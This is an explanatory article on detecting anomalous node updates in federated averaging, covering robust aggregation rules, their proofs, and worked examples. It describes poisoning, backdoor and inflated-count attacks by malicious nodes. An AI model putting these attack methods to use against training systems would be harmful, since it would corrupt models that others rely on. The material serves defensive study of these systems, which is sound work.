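# Detecting anomalous node updates in federated averaging: consistency checks and down-weighting of outliers

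## Federated averaging and how a node's update can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with their many owners, who may be phone users, hospitals or banks. Each owner's machine trains a copy of the model locally and sends only the result to a central server. The server merges the results into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the usual merging method, federated averaging. By 2019, Google was using federated learning in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple was using it in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

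*A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) points out that the server can inspect neither the data nor the local training. A participant with mislabelled photos, a buggy app or bad intentions returns a list of numbers, as every participant does, and the server must judge the update from those numbers alone. McMahan and colleagues listed "corrupted updates" among the practical issues their experiments did not address.

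### One round of training

Papers call the participants clients or workers; the word node covers both. A typical round, in Avent and colleagues' account, has five steps.

1. The server selects some of the nodes that are available. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected nodes download the current model, which is a long vector of adjustable numbers called parameters.
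3. Each node trains the model on its own examples. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the model's error rises fastest), moves the parameters a little the opposite way, and goes on to the next batch.
4. The server collects the results and averages them.
5. The server applies the average to the shared model.

The average gives more weight to nodes with more data:

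$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, $K$ is the number of nodes in the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on node $k$, and $n$ is the sum of the $n_k$. The update $\Delta_k$ is the model node $k$ ends up with minus the model it received. McMahan and colleagues wrote the formula with the full parameter vectors instead of the differences, which gives the same new model because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one.

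Suppose five nodes with equal amounts of data train a model with two parameters. Nodes 1 to 4 return the updates (1.0, 1.0), (1.2, 0.8), (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0), which average (1.05, 0.975). Node 5 returns (-10, -10). The mean of all five is (-1.16, -1.22), so the shared model moves almost exactly opposite to the direction on which the other four nodes agree. If the operator of node 5 knew the other updates, they could instead send (-4.2, -3.9), which would make the mean zero and stop the training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) starts from the fact that a single Byzantine node, meaning one that may send anything, can manipulate a plain average.

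How much one node matters depends on the type of federation. Cross-device federations consist of phones or sensors, up to ten billion of them according to Avent and colleagues' survey, and the server typically samples 50 to 5,000 per round. A given phone will probably take part only once, and the server generally cannot identify it if it returns. Cross-silo federations join some 2 to 100 organisations, which the server can identify and which take part in most rounds. One bad hospital among five therefore has about a fifth of the weight in most rounds, but the server can keep a record of it. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with people who build cross-silo systems, reports that the best-known production systems are cross-device.

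### Why an update diverges

Honest nodes can send updates that point in different directions because their data is heterogeneous ("non-IID" in most papers). Avent and colleagues give several examples: people's handwriting differs in slant and stroke width, photos of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos, parked cars are covered in snow only in some regions, and two people may label the same sentence with different sentiments. They warn that a server that discards updates far from the median may be excluding a long tail of unusual users.

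The number of examples a node holds also affects its update. A node that passes $E$ times over its $n_k$ examples in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ training steps. With five passes and batches of ten, a node with 600 examples takes 300 steps and a node with 60 takes 30. More steps often move the model further from where it started.

A node's data can also contain errors. A user may tap "not relevant" by accident, or a cheap camera's picture may be scaled up to a higher resolution before it reaches the model. *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025) reports that when researchers deliberately corrupted one node's labels in a federation that learned to outline teeth in X-rays, that node's training loss (the model's error on the node's own examples) drifted away from that of the other nodes.

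Software bugs can corrupt good data before it reaches the model. Avent and colleagues mention preprocessing bugs that invert pixels or run words together. An engineer with access to the data would soon notice these, but a federated server cannot detect them directly. Hardware faults can be even harder to catch, because some faulty chips return wrong results without any error signal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes faults that error-correcting codes miss and that may recur only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads.

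The best measurements of such faults come from data centres, not federated training. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and ran each beside a healthy machine doing the same training. In a single training step, the faulty gradient differed from the true one by at most 5.1% of the true gradient's length. The updates from nodes 1 and 2 in the example, both good, differ by 20% of the length of node 1's update, so an error of 5.1% would not stand out from ordinary differences between nodes. Although most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy ones, the damage can be large. One fine-tuning run ended with zero accuracy on a question-answering test where the healthy machine scored 90.79%.

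An attacker can tamper with the data or with the update. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, list wrong labels, added noise and planted triggers as attacks on the data. To corrupt the update, an attacker can reverse the signs of its numbers, enlarge them or replace them with random ones. Poisoned data do harm by changing the update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning. They suspected that data poisoning is the weaker of the two but knew of no proof.

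Nodes may fabricate updates without intending harm. According to *SMTFL* (2025), some nodes in paid, crowdsourced projects invent updates because they lack data, while others skip the training and return the shared model with small changes to save computation. A node can also benefit from exaggerating. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses a simplified task in which each node reports one noisy number and the server announces the mean. If a node's true value is far enough above the group's, inflating its report brings the mean closer to what that node needs but makes it less useful to the others.

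An update's values are not reliable evidence of motive. Node 5's update of (-10, -10) could come from an attacker or from a programmer who got a sign wrong and set the step size too high.

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, as node 5 does. A backdoor attack leaves the model working normally except on inputs that carry a trigger, where it makes an error the attacker chose. Avent and colleagues give the example of a small visual mark that makes a classifier call green cars birds. The trigger can also occur naturally, such as the green paint itself. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss a backdoor, and the updates that plant it can look much like those from honest nodes.

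### Measuring disagreement

Most consistency checks rest on three measurements. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$. The Euclidean distance between two updates is the length of their difference, $\lVert\Delta_j-\Delta_k\rVert$. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(\Delta_j,\Delta_k)=\frac{\Delta_j\cdot\Delta_k}{\lVert\Delta_j\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}$$

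The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two updates entry by entry and adding up the products. The whole fraction is 1 when the updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Node | Update | Length | Distance from node 1 | Cosine with node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.981 |
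| 3 | (0.9, 1.1) | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.995 |
| 4 | (1.1, 1.0) | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| 5 | (-10, -10) | 14.14 | 15.56 | -1.000 |

The example is designed so that node 5 stands out in every column. An update of (-1, -1) would pass a length check, and (10, 10) would pass a cosine check. Real updates also contain far more numbers. One small digit-recognition network in McMahan and colleagues' tests had 1,663,370 parameters, and each measurement reduces them all to a single number.

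Cosine similarity works only on updates, not on full parameter vectors. Suppose the shared model stood at (100, 100) before the round. Node 1 then holds the full vector (101, 101) and node 5 holds (90, 90). The cosine between those vectors is exactly 1, even though the updates point in opposite directions, because the common starting point dominates both vectors. Euclidean distance is the same for updates and full vectors because the starting point cancels. Both measurements require the server to see individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum, prevents this.

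What an update is compared with matters as much as the measure used. Comparing each update with the mean fails here because node 5's update has pulled the mean towards itself. Node 5's cosine with the mean, (-1.16, -1.22), is almost exactly 1, while the four good nodes all score below -0.97. A check that flagged updates pointing away from the mean would therefore flag every good node and pass the bad one.

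Two rates describe such mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of good nodes that the check flags, and the false negative rate is the share of bad nodes that it misses. In the case just described, both are 100%. When bad nodes are rare, most flagged nodes can be good even if both rates are low. For example, if 10 of 1,000 nodes are bad, a check with false positive and false negative rates of 10% flags 99 good nodes and 9 bad ones.

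### Filtering, down-weighting and clipping

A server can exclude a suspicious update (filtering), give it less weight (down-weighting) or reduce its magnitude (clipping). Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median instead of the mean, limit the influence of outliers without necessarily flagging any node.

*FLARE* (2025), a scheme that scores nodes by reliability, combines two of these treatments. It multiplies each node's weight $n_k$ by a reputation score $R_k$ and divides by the new total, so that the weights still add up to one. Filtering is the extreme case in which every score is 0 or 1. *FLARE* also clips, multiplying each update by

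$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right)$$

where the limit $C$ depends on the median length of the updates. Anything shorter than $C$ stays as it is, and anything longer shrinks to length $C$ and keeps its direction. In the five-node example, with $C$ equal to the median length of 1.44, the treatments give these averages:

| Treatment | Average update |
|---|---|
| None | (-1.16, -1.22) |
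| Filtering node 5 | (1.05, 0.975) |
| Down-weighting node 5 to a tenth | (0.78, 0.71) |
| Clipping all updates to length 1.44 | (0.63, 0.57) |

Filtering works best here because the server's suspicion is correct. If the server had filtered out an honest node with rare data, the model would have lost what it could learn only from those data, whereas down-weighting would have kept some of it. Clipping doesn't require the server to suspect any node, since the same limit applies to all of them. It limits the size of an update but doesn't change its direction, so a backdoor update that is small enough passes through unchanged.

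### Overstated example counts

The averaging formula also takes a count $n_k$ from each node, which none of the three measurements checks. Shi and colleagues observe that the server normally trusts this count because checking it would mean looking at the data. If node 5 claims three times its true number of examples, its weight rises from 1/5 to 3/7 and the mean moves to (-3.69, -3.73). A node can thus corrupt both its own contribution and how the server handles it, a combination that the signal-processing overview *Federated Learning* (2021) regards as peculiar to the federated setting. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, also describe nodes that exaggerate their resources before training begins in order to be selected.

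An inflated sample count harms the model even when the update is genuine. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 nodes, ten of them active per round, with one node reporting triple its real count. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell by 2.58%.

Shi and colleagues tried a version that is harder to notice. Eight of their 20 nodes held only 100 images each but claimed to hold about as many as the others, which had 2,500. These eight trained normally on the images they had. Under two filtering rules that drop updates lying far from the rest, accuracy fell by about 20%, compared with 2% to 5% when the same share of nodes flipped labels or reversed signs. A shortage of data probably explains little of that gap, since the cruder attacks also left only twelve useful nodes.

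Wu and colleagues propose estimating the node's example count from the training itself. Dividing the total distance the model moved by the average step size gives roughly the number of steps, and multiplying that by the batch size gives the number of examples. In their simulations, this restored nearly all the lost accuracy. But the node also supplies the average gradient and a correction factor used in the estimate, and the simulated node misreported only its count.

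## Proofs: how far bad nodes can move a robust average

Correct example counts would not make federated averaging safe. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that an attacker who controls one node and knows the other updates can make a weighted mean equal any vector, whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses. To turn the average in the five-node example into (3, -3), the attacker has node 5 send (10.8, -18.9). If the server cuts node 5's weight to a tenth, the attacker can produce the same average by sending a longer vector. Weights that the server sets in advance, for example from a node's record in earlier rounds, therefore do not limit the damage by themselves.

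Robust aggregation rules limit the damage using the updates that arrive in the current round. In the proofs below, $f$ of the $K$ nodes are bad. The server does not know which ones, but the bad nodes may know the rule and all the other updates, and they may work together. Most of the proofs cover nodes that send a single gradient per round rather than the result of many local steps, and most give every node equal weight.

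### Krum and Multi-Krum

One simple rule is to use the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This withstands one bad node but not two. Suppose a sixth node joins the example and the attacker controls both it and node 5. Node 5 sends (-100, -100) and node 6 sends (-19.16, -19.22), which is the mean of all six updates. The mean has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to the updates, so the server selects node 6's update.

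Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, avoids this by leaving the farthest updates out of the comparison. The server does the following:

1. It calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each node, it adds up the squared distances to the $K-f-2$ nearest other updates. The total is the node's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

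With five nodes and one assumed bad node, each score covers two neighbours. Nodes 1 to 4 score 0.03, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.06, and node 5 scores 484. Node 1 has the lowest score, so the server uses its update, (1.0, 1.0).

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires $2f+2<K$, so tolerating one bad node takes five nodes and tolerating two takes seven. It also assumes that all good nodes draw their examples from the same distribution, so that their gradients scatter at random around the true gradient $g$. If $s$ is the typical distance of a good gradient from $g$, the proof needs

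$$\eta\, s<\lVert g\rVert,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{2\left(K-f+\frac{f(K-f-2)+f^2(K-f-1)}{K-2f-2}\right)}$$

Krum's output then lies, on average, within $\eta s$ of the true gradient, which is close enough for the model to move downhill. In the example, $\eta$ is 4.2 and the good updates typically lie 0.16 from their mean, so $\eta s$ is about 0.66, well below the mean's length of 1.43. The condition is much harder to meet in larger federations. With 10 bad nodes among 100, $\eta$ is 21, so the noise must be less than a twenty-first of the gradient's length. With 40 bad nodes among 100, $\eta$ rises to 104.

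The proof has to cover the case in which the server selects a bad node's update. This happens only if the update's score is no higher than that of any good node. A good node's score excludes the $f+1$ updates farthest from its own, and at most $f$ of those are bad. So at least one good update is at least as far away as every neighbour that counts towards the score, including any bad ones. The distances between good updates therefore limit a good node's score, which in turn limits how far away a selected bad update can be.

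As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains, so the condition eventually fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the error surface is almost flat. Larger batches help, since a batch 100 times the size cuts the noise to a tenth.

Krum's running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. Each round, the server computes 4,950 pairwise distances for 100 nodes and about 12.5 million for 5,000 nodes, and each distance calculation uses every parameter in the model.

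Krum also discards the updates of all the good nodes it does not select. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead. In the example, averaging the four lowest-scoring updates gives (1.05, 0.975), the mean of the good nodes. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that runs Krum repeatedly and removes the winner each time, but left open the faster version that ranks the nodes only once. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gave a guarantee for a close variant of the faster version, valid for any $f$ below $K/2$. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call theirs the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. This overlooks the 2022 result, but they do give explicit bounds under a newer definition of robustness. When bad nodes are rare, their bound is better for Multi-Krum than for Krum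 if the server averages more than about 17% of the updates.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. In the example, the sorted values are -10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for the first parameter and -10, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for the second, so the median is (1.0, 1.0). The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end gives (1.0, 0.933).

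If fewer than half the nodes are bad, the median of each entry falls between the lowest and highest good values. The same holds for the trimmed mean if the server drops at least $f$ values at each end. If it drops fewer, the trimmed mean can fall outside that range. For example, if node 4 also sends (-10, -10) and the server still drops one value at each end, one -10 remains in each entry and the trimmed mean is (-2.70, -2.73). The median would be (0.9, 0.8).

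Yin and colleagues' main result is about the finished model. They assume that each node holds the same number of examples $n_k$, all drawn independently from one distribution, and that the expected error is a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) function of the parameters, which is true of some simple models but not of neural networks. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones is then at most

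$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}}\left(\frac{f}{K}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

for the trimmed mean. The median has an additional term of $1/n_k$, which matters when nodes hold few examples. The second term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error, which would be there without any bad nodes. The two terms are equal when $f=\sqrt{K}$, for example with 10 bad nodes among 100. Adding more nodes reduces the sampling error but not the effect of a given share of bad nodes, which shrinks only if each node has more data.

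No algorithm can beat this rate, again up to constants and logarithmic factors. Yin and colleagues proved this by considering a simple learning task, estimating the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. They also extended the upper bounds to error functions that are not bowl-shaped, but there they guarantee only that training reaches a point with a small gradient.

The trimmed mean assumes that extreme gradients are very rare (sub-exponential tails) and needs a known upper limit on the share of bad nodes. The median tolerates heavier tails and doesn't require knowing that limit. Both take little compute, since the server's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes and parameters.

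### The geometric median and down-weighting by distance

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. It is robust because the distances are not squared, so every update pulls equally hard however far away it is. Minimizing the sum of squared distances gives the mean, where an update's pull grows with its distance. In the example, the geometric median is (1.0, 1.0), and it would stay there if node 5 sent (-1000, -1000).

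There is no formula that gives the geometric median directly. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, an older method that computes a series of weighted means. At the geometric median $v$ the pulls balance, so (unless $v$ coincides with one of the updates)

$$\sum_k a_k\frac{\Delta_k-v}{\lVert\Delta_k-v\rVert}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=\frac{\sum_k b_k\Delta_k}{\sum_k b_k},\qquad b_k=\frac{a_k}{\lVert\Delta_k-v\rVert}$$

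where $a_k$ is the weight node $k$ starts with. The geometric median is thus a weighted mean in which each node's weight is divided by its distance from the result. Since the weights depend on $v$ and $v$ depends on the weights, the server starts with a guess, calculates the weights, takes the weighted mean as the next guess and repeats. In the version that *FedSECA* (2024) writes out, the server replaces any distance below a small number $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon$, which avoids dividing by zero when the guess lands on an update. Starting from the plain mean, the example develops like this:

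| Pass | Node 5's share of the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 20% | (-1.16, -1.22) |
| 1 | 5.9% | (0.40, 0.33) |
| 2 | 1.6% | (0.88, 0.80) |
| 3 | 0.5% | (0.99, 0.93) |

This rule is therefore a form of down-weighting, though it looks like a statistical formula. The weight falls as the update moves away, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a longer vector, as they could if the weight were fixed at a tenth. Each pass takes about as much computation as a mean, and *FedSECA* uses three passes in its experiments.

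Overstated example counts are a problem again if the server uses them as the starting weights $a_k$. If node 5 claims five times its real number, it holds 5/9 of the total weight. When one node has more than half the weight, the geometric median equals that node's update, so the result is (-10, -10). Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, as defined above, ignore example counts, so overstating them has no effect, but a node with 60 examples then counts as much as one with 600.

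*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) gave an early proof for this family of rules. The server divides the nodes into groups, averages within each group and takes the geometric median of the group averages. The method tolerates bad nodes up to just below half of the total, and the bad nodes may change from round to round. Yin and colleagues point out that one bad node in every group is enough to defeat it.

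### Clipping and centred clipping

Clipping offers the simplest guarantee. If the length limit is $C$, one node contributes at most $C/K$ to the mean. With a limit of 1.5 in the example, the four good updates pass unchanged and contribute (0.84, 0.78) to the mean. Node 5 can move the mean by at most 0.3, and it moves it to about (0.63, 0.57).

That is a worse result than the other rules give, because clipping limits an update's distance from zero when what matters is its distance from the good updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi's centred clipping measures from a guess $v$ of the right answer, such as the previous round's result. Their paper *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) gives the one-step version as

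$$v+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k-v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k-v\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the guess from the previous round is (0.9, 0.9) and the limit $\tau$ is 0.5. The four good updates all lie within 0.5 of that guess, so they keep their full effect, while node 5 can shift the result by only 0.1. The result is (0.95, 0.89), much closer to the good nodes' mean of (1.05, 0.975). With a poor guess, the same limit would also reduce the good nodes' effect.

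The full method adds momentum. Each node sends a running average of its gradients in place of the latest one:

$$m_t=\beta\, m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t$$

Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ reduces noise that is independent from batch to batch to about 23% of its original size. This helps against an attacker who pushes slightly in the same direction every round. Each push may be too small to notice, but Karimireddy and colleagues report that the pushes add up and break most earlier robust methods. Momentum averages out the honest noise that hides the push and leaves the push at full strength. It cannot remove lasting differences between honest nodes with heterogeneous data.

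Both kinds of clipping take little more computation than a mean. Neither requires assuming how many nodes are bad, but both need a length limit, which may not be easier to choose. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that clipping with a fixed limit before applying a robust rule helps against some attacks but is useless or harmful against others.

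### Comparing the guarantees

These theorems make different assumptions, which makes them hard to compare. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) introduced a common measure that applies to a single round and assumes nothing about where the updates come from. A rule with output $A$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $K-f$ updates,

$$\lVert A-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2\ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\lVert\Delta_k-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2$$

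where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the mean of the set. The inequality must hold for every such set because any of them might be the good nodes. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the good updates' own spread. In the example the spread of nodes 1 to 4 is 0.024. The median's squared error is 0.13 times that, and the plain mean's is about 400 times.

The guarantees are much weaker than those single results because they cover the worst possible updates. The table gives the best upper bounds on $\kappa$ from *Fixing by Mixing* and from Bareilles and colleagues' paper, calculated for three federations. The last row gives a lower bound on $\kappa$ that applies to every rule.

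| Rule | 1 bad of 5 | 10 bad of 100 | 40 bad of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 7.8 | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging $K-f$ updates | 4.4 | 2.6 | 17.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 7.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Floor for any rule | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2 |

With few bad nodes, the trimmed mean has the best guarantee because it still averages most of the values. Krum returns a single update, which typically lies about one spread from the mean even if every node is good. With 40% bad nodes, the ranking of the guarantees changes, but the guarantees are upper bounds, and the true worst cases may be closer together.

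Clipping with a fixed limit isn't in the table because it has no finite $\kappa$. If the four good nodes sent identical updates, their spread would be zero and every rule in the table would return exactly their common value, but clipping would still let node 5 move the mean away from that value.

*Fixing by Mixing* also describes a mixing step that improves the weaker rules. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each update with the mean of the $K-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. In the example, all four good updates become (1.05, 0.975), node 5's becomes (-1.73, -1.78), and both Krum and the median then return the good nodes' mean exactly. The proven gain is large only when bad nodes are rare. With 1 bad node in 100, the paper's bound for Krum falls from 6.1 to about 0.6, but with 10 in 100 the bound after mixing is 6.9, no better than before.

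### Why half the nodes is the limit

Suppose two nodes send (1, 1) and two others send (-10, -10). The first pair may be good and the second bad, or the other way round. The server receives the same four updates in both cases, so any rule that uses only the updates must give the same answer in both, and in at least one of them the answer is off by at least half the distance between the pairs. The attacker can make that distance, and therefore the error, as large as they like. An attacker who controls more than half the nodes can do at least as much damage. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that for some kinds of heterogeneous data, the fraction of bad nodes a rule can tolerate is even lower.

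A server can avoid the limit by keeping a list of models instead of a single one. *LiD-FL* does this and guarantees, with a certain probability, that at least one model on the list is sound. Identifying a sound model then requires information from outside the updates.

A similar argument explains the floor in the table. Let $f$ nodes send 1 and the other $K-f$ send 0. If the nodes that sent 0 are all the good nodes, they agree exactly, so a rule with a finite $\kappa$ has to return 0. But the nodes that sent 1 may be good too, with $f$ of the zeros coming from bad nodes. The good nodes' mean is then $f/(K-f)$, but the rule receives the same values as before, so it still returns 0 and ignores the $f$ good nodes that disagree with the rest. Dividing the squared error by the good nodes' spread gives $f/(K-2f)$, which grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $K$.

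### The cost of guessing the number of bad nodes

The server has to estimate how many nodes are bad. Krum uses this estimate to choose how many neighbours to count, and the trimmed mean uses it to choose how many values to drop. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed what happens when the server assumes $\hat f$ bad nodes but the true number is $f$.

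If the guess is too low, there may be no guarantee at all. The authors prove that a rule built for $\hat f$ bad nodes can be moved arbitrarily far by more of them, with the trimmed mean as their example, and that training can diverge whatever step size the server chooses. If the guess is too high, the floor on $\kappa$ rises from $f/(K-2f)$ to

$$\frac{\hat f}{K-f-\hat f}$$

which follows from the argument with zeros and ones when $\hat f$ nodes send 1. For 16 nodes of which 4 are bad, the floor is 0.5 with the right guess and 1.4 with a guess of 7.

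When nobody attacks, $f=0$ and the formula becomes $\hat f/(K-\hat f)$, which Yang, Shi and Li (2025) had already proved for that case in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*. The worst-case error without an attack therefore increases with the number of bad nodes the rule protects against. It is zero for the plain mean, which protects against none.

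Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to whole training runs with several local steps per round. In the worst case, the squared length of the gradient never settles below $G^2$ times the floor on $\kappa$, where $G$ bounds how much the good nodes' gradients differ. If all nodes have identical data, $G$ is zero and a high guess does no harm. They also found a rule whose error grows in the same proportion, but the constants in their upper bounds multiply to 7,560. The theory describes how the damage grows with the guess but gives very little indication of how large the damage would be in a real federation.

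For that, they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, with the data split among 16 nodes, using the trimmed mean. The bad nodes sent random numbers. The table shows accuracy as a percentage; guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

| Assumed bad nodes | None bad, similar data | None bad, very uneven data | Four bad, similar data | Four bad, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
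| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

When the nodes hold similar data, the server should overestimate the number of bad nodes, because assuming one too few lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, while assuming three too many lowers it by 2. With very uneven data, however, assuming seven bad nodes when there are none lowers accuracy by 22 points, more than many attacks would.

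The last row also describes the median, because dropping seven values from each end of 16 leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. Using the median doesn't require assuming a number of bad nodes, because it always trims as if there were as many as possible. It therefore loses correspondingly more accuracy when there is no attack.

In cross-device federations, even an accurate estimate of the overall share of bad phones does not determine how many will be in a given round, because the number varies from sample to sample. If 10% of all phones are bad and the server samples 50 at random, it will get five bad ones on average but more than five in 38% of rounds. For its assumed maximum to hold in 99% of rounds, the server must set it at ten. It then accepts the drawbacks of guarding against ten bad phones in every round, although most rounds contain about half as many.

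### Bounded damage without a culprit

A server that runs these rules learns little about which nodes are bad. In the example, the trimmed mean drops node 5's value in both entries, but it also drops values from two good nodes, node 2 in the first entry and node 3 in the second. Krum discards three good updates along with the bad one, and its proof doesn't rule out that the update it selects is bad. Krum's scores and the geometric median's weights could serve as measures of suspicion, and in the example they clearly single out node 5, but none of the theorems gives a false positive or false negative rate for that use.

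The theorems also don't rule out harm within the bound. They limit how far the result can be from the good nodes' mean, but a backdoor may need only a small shift in the right direction. Chen et al. and Karimireddy et al. both restrict their work to attacks on overall accuracy.

The proofs treat faults and malice alike. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, counts software bugs and biased local data among the causes of Byzantine failure, along with attackers. The theorems therefore make the safe but pessimistic assumption that a node with mislabelled photos can do as much as an attacker who knows every other update. Avent and colleagues had suspected that poisoned data does less harm than poisoned updates, and *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that nodes free to send anything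 can harm a model's accuracy on new data strictly more than even the best possible data poisoning. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when only the labels are poisoned, the plain mean beats leading robust rules, provided the nodes' data is heterogeneous enough.

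## Proofs: why an unusual honest node can look like an attacker

The error bounds for robust rules grow with the spread among honest nodes' updates. Momentum cannot remove the part of that spread caused by lasting differences in the nodes' data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that these differences limit how good the final model can be, whatever the server does with the updates.

### One rare dataset or one attacker

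Suppose ten nodes train a model with a single parameter $w$, and each node's data favours some value of it. Nine nodes report 0 and the tenth reports 10. If the tenth node is honest, the best shared model is the mean of all ten values, which is 1. If it is malicious, the best model for the other nine is 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to choose the same $w$ in both. Choosing 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 in either case, and any other choice gives a larger error in at least one of them.

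More rounds of training don't help to tell the two cases apart. Suppose a node whose data favours the value $a$ has the error $\frac12(w-a)^2$, so its gradient is $w-a$. In every round, the first nine nodes, with $a=0$, send $w$, and the tenth, with $a=10$, sends $w-10$. An attacker can also calculate and send $w-10$, so the updates are identical in both cases.

The general theorem assumes that the good nodes' gradients differ by a limited amount:

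$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\lVert g_k(w)-\bar g(w)\rVert^2\le\zeta^2\quad\text{for every model } w$$

Here $S$ is the set of good nodes, $g_k(w)$ is node $k$'s gradient on all its data, $\bar g(w)$ is the good nodes' mean gradient, and $\zeta^2$ is the limit on their spread. Let $\delta=f/K$ be the share of bad nodes, and let $\mu$ measure how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. For any training method, there are nodes that meet this condition and for which the finished model has

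$$\lVert\bar g(w)\rVert^2\ge\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{excess error}\ge\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{8\mu}$$

The excess error is the good nodes' average error minus the lowest average they could have reached. The example uses the proof's construction with $\delta=0.1$, $\mu=1$ and $\zeta^2=10$. The first bound is then 0.25, the square of the unavoidable 0.5.

Yin and colleagues assume that all nodes draw from one distribution, so their bound for the trimmed mean shrinks as each node gathers more data. The bound here doesn't shrink because it allows the nodes' distributions to differ. For example, a node in a snowy region can collect a million more photos of parked cars without its data becoming any more like data from a desert.

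Down-weighting is a compromise between the two cases. If the server assigns a probability of 0.8 to the tenth node being honest, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is 0.8. Giving the tenth node a weight of 0.78 and the others a weight of 1 produces this answer. But the probability can't be determined from the updates, since they are the same in both cases.

### What bucketing repairs

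Many robust rules do much worse than this limit, even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of honest nodes split almost evenly between -1 and +1. With 51 nodes at -1 and 50 at +1, the mean is about -0.01, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return -1, ignoring nearly half of the nodes.

Bucketing is a step that the server adds before the robust rule:

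1. It shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into groups (buckets) of $s$ and averages each group.
3. It applies the robust rule to the group averages.

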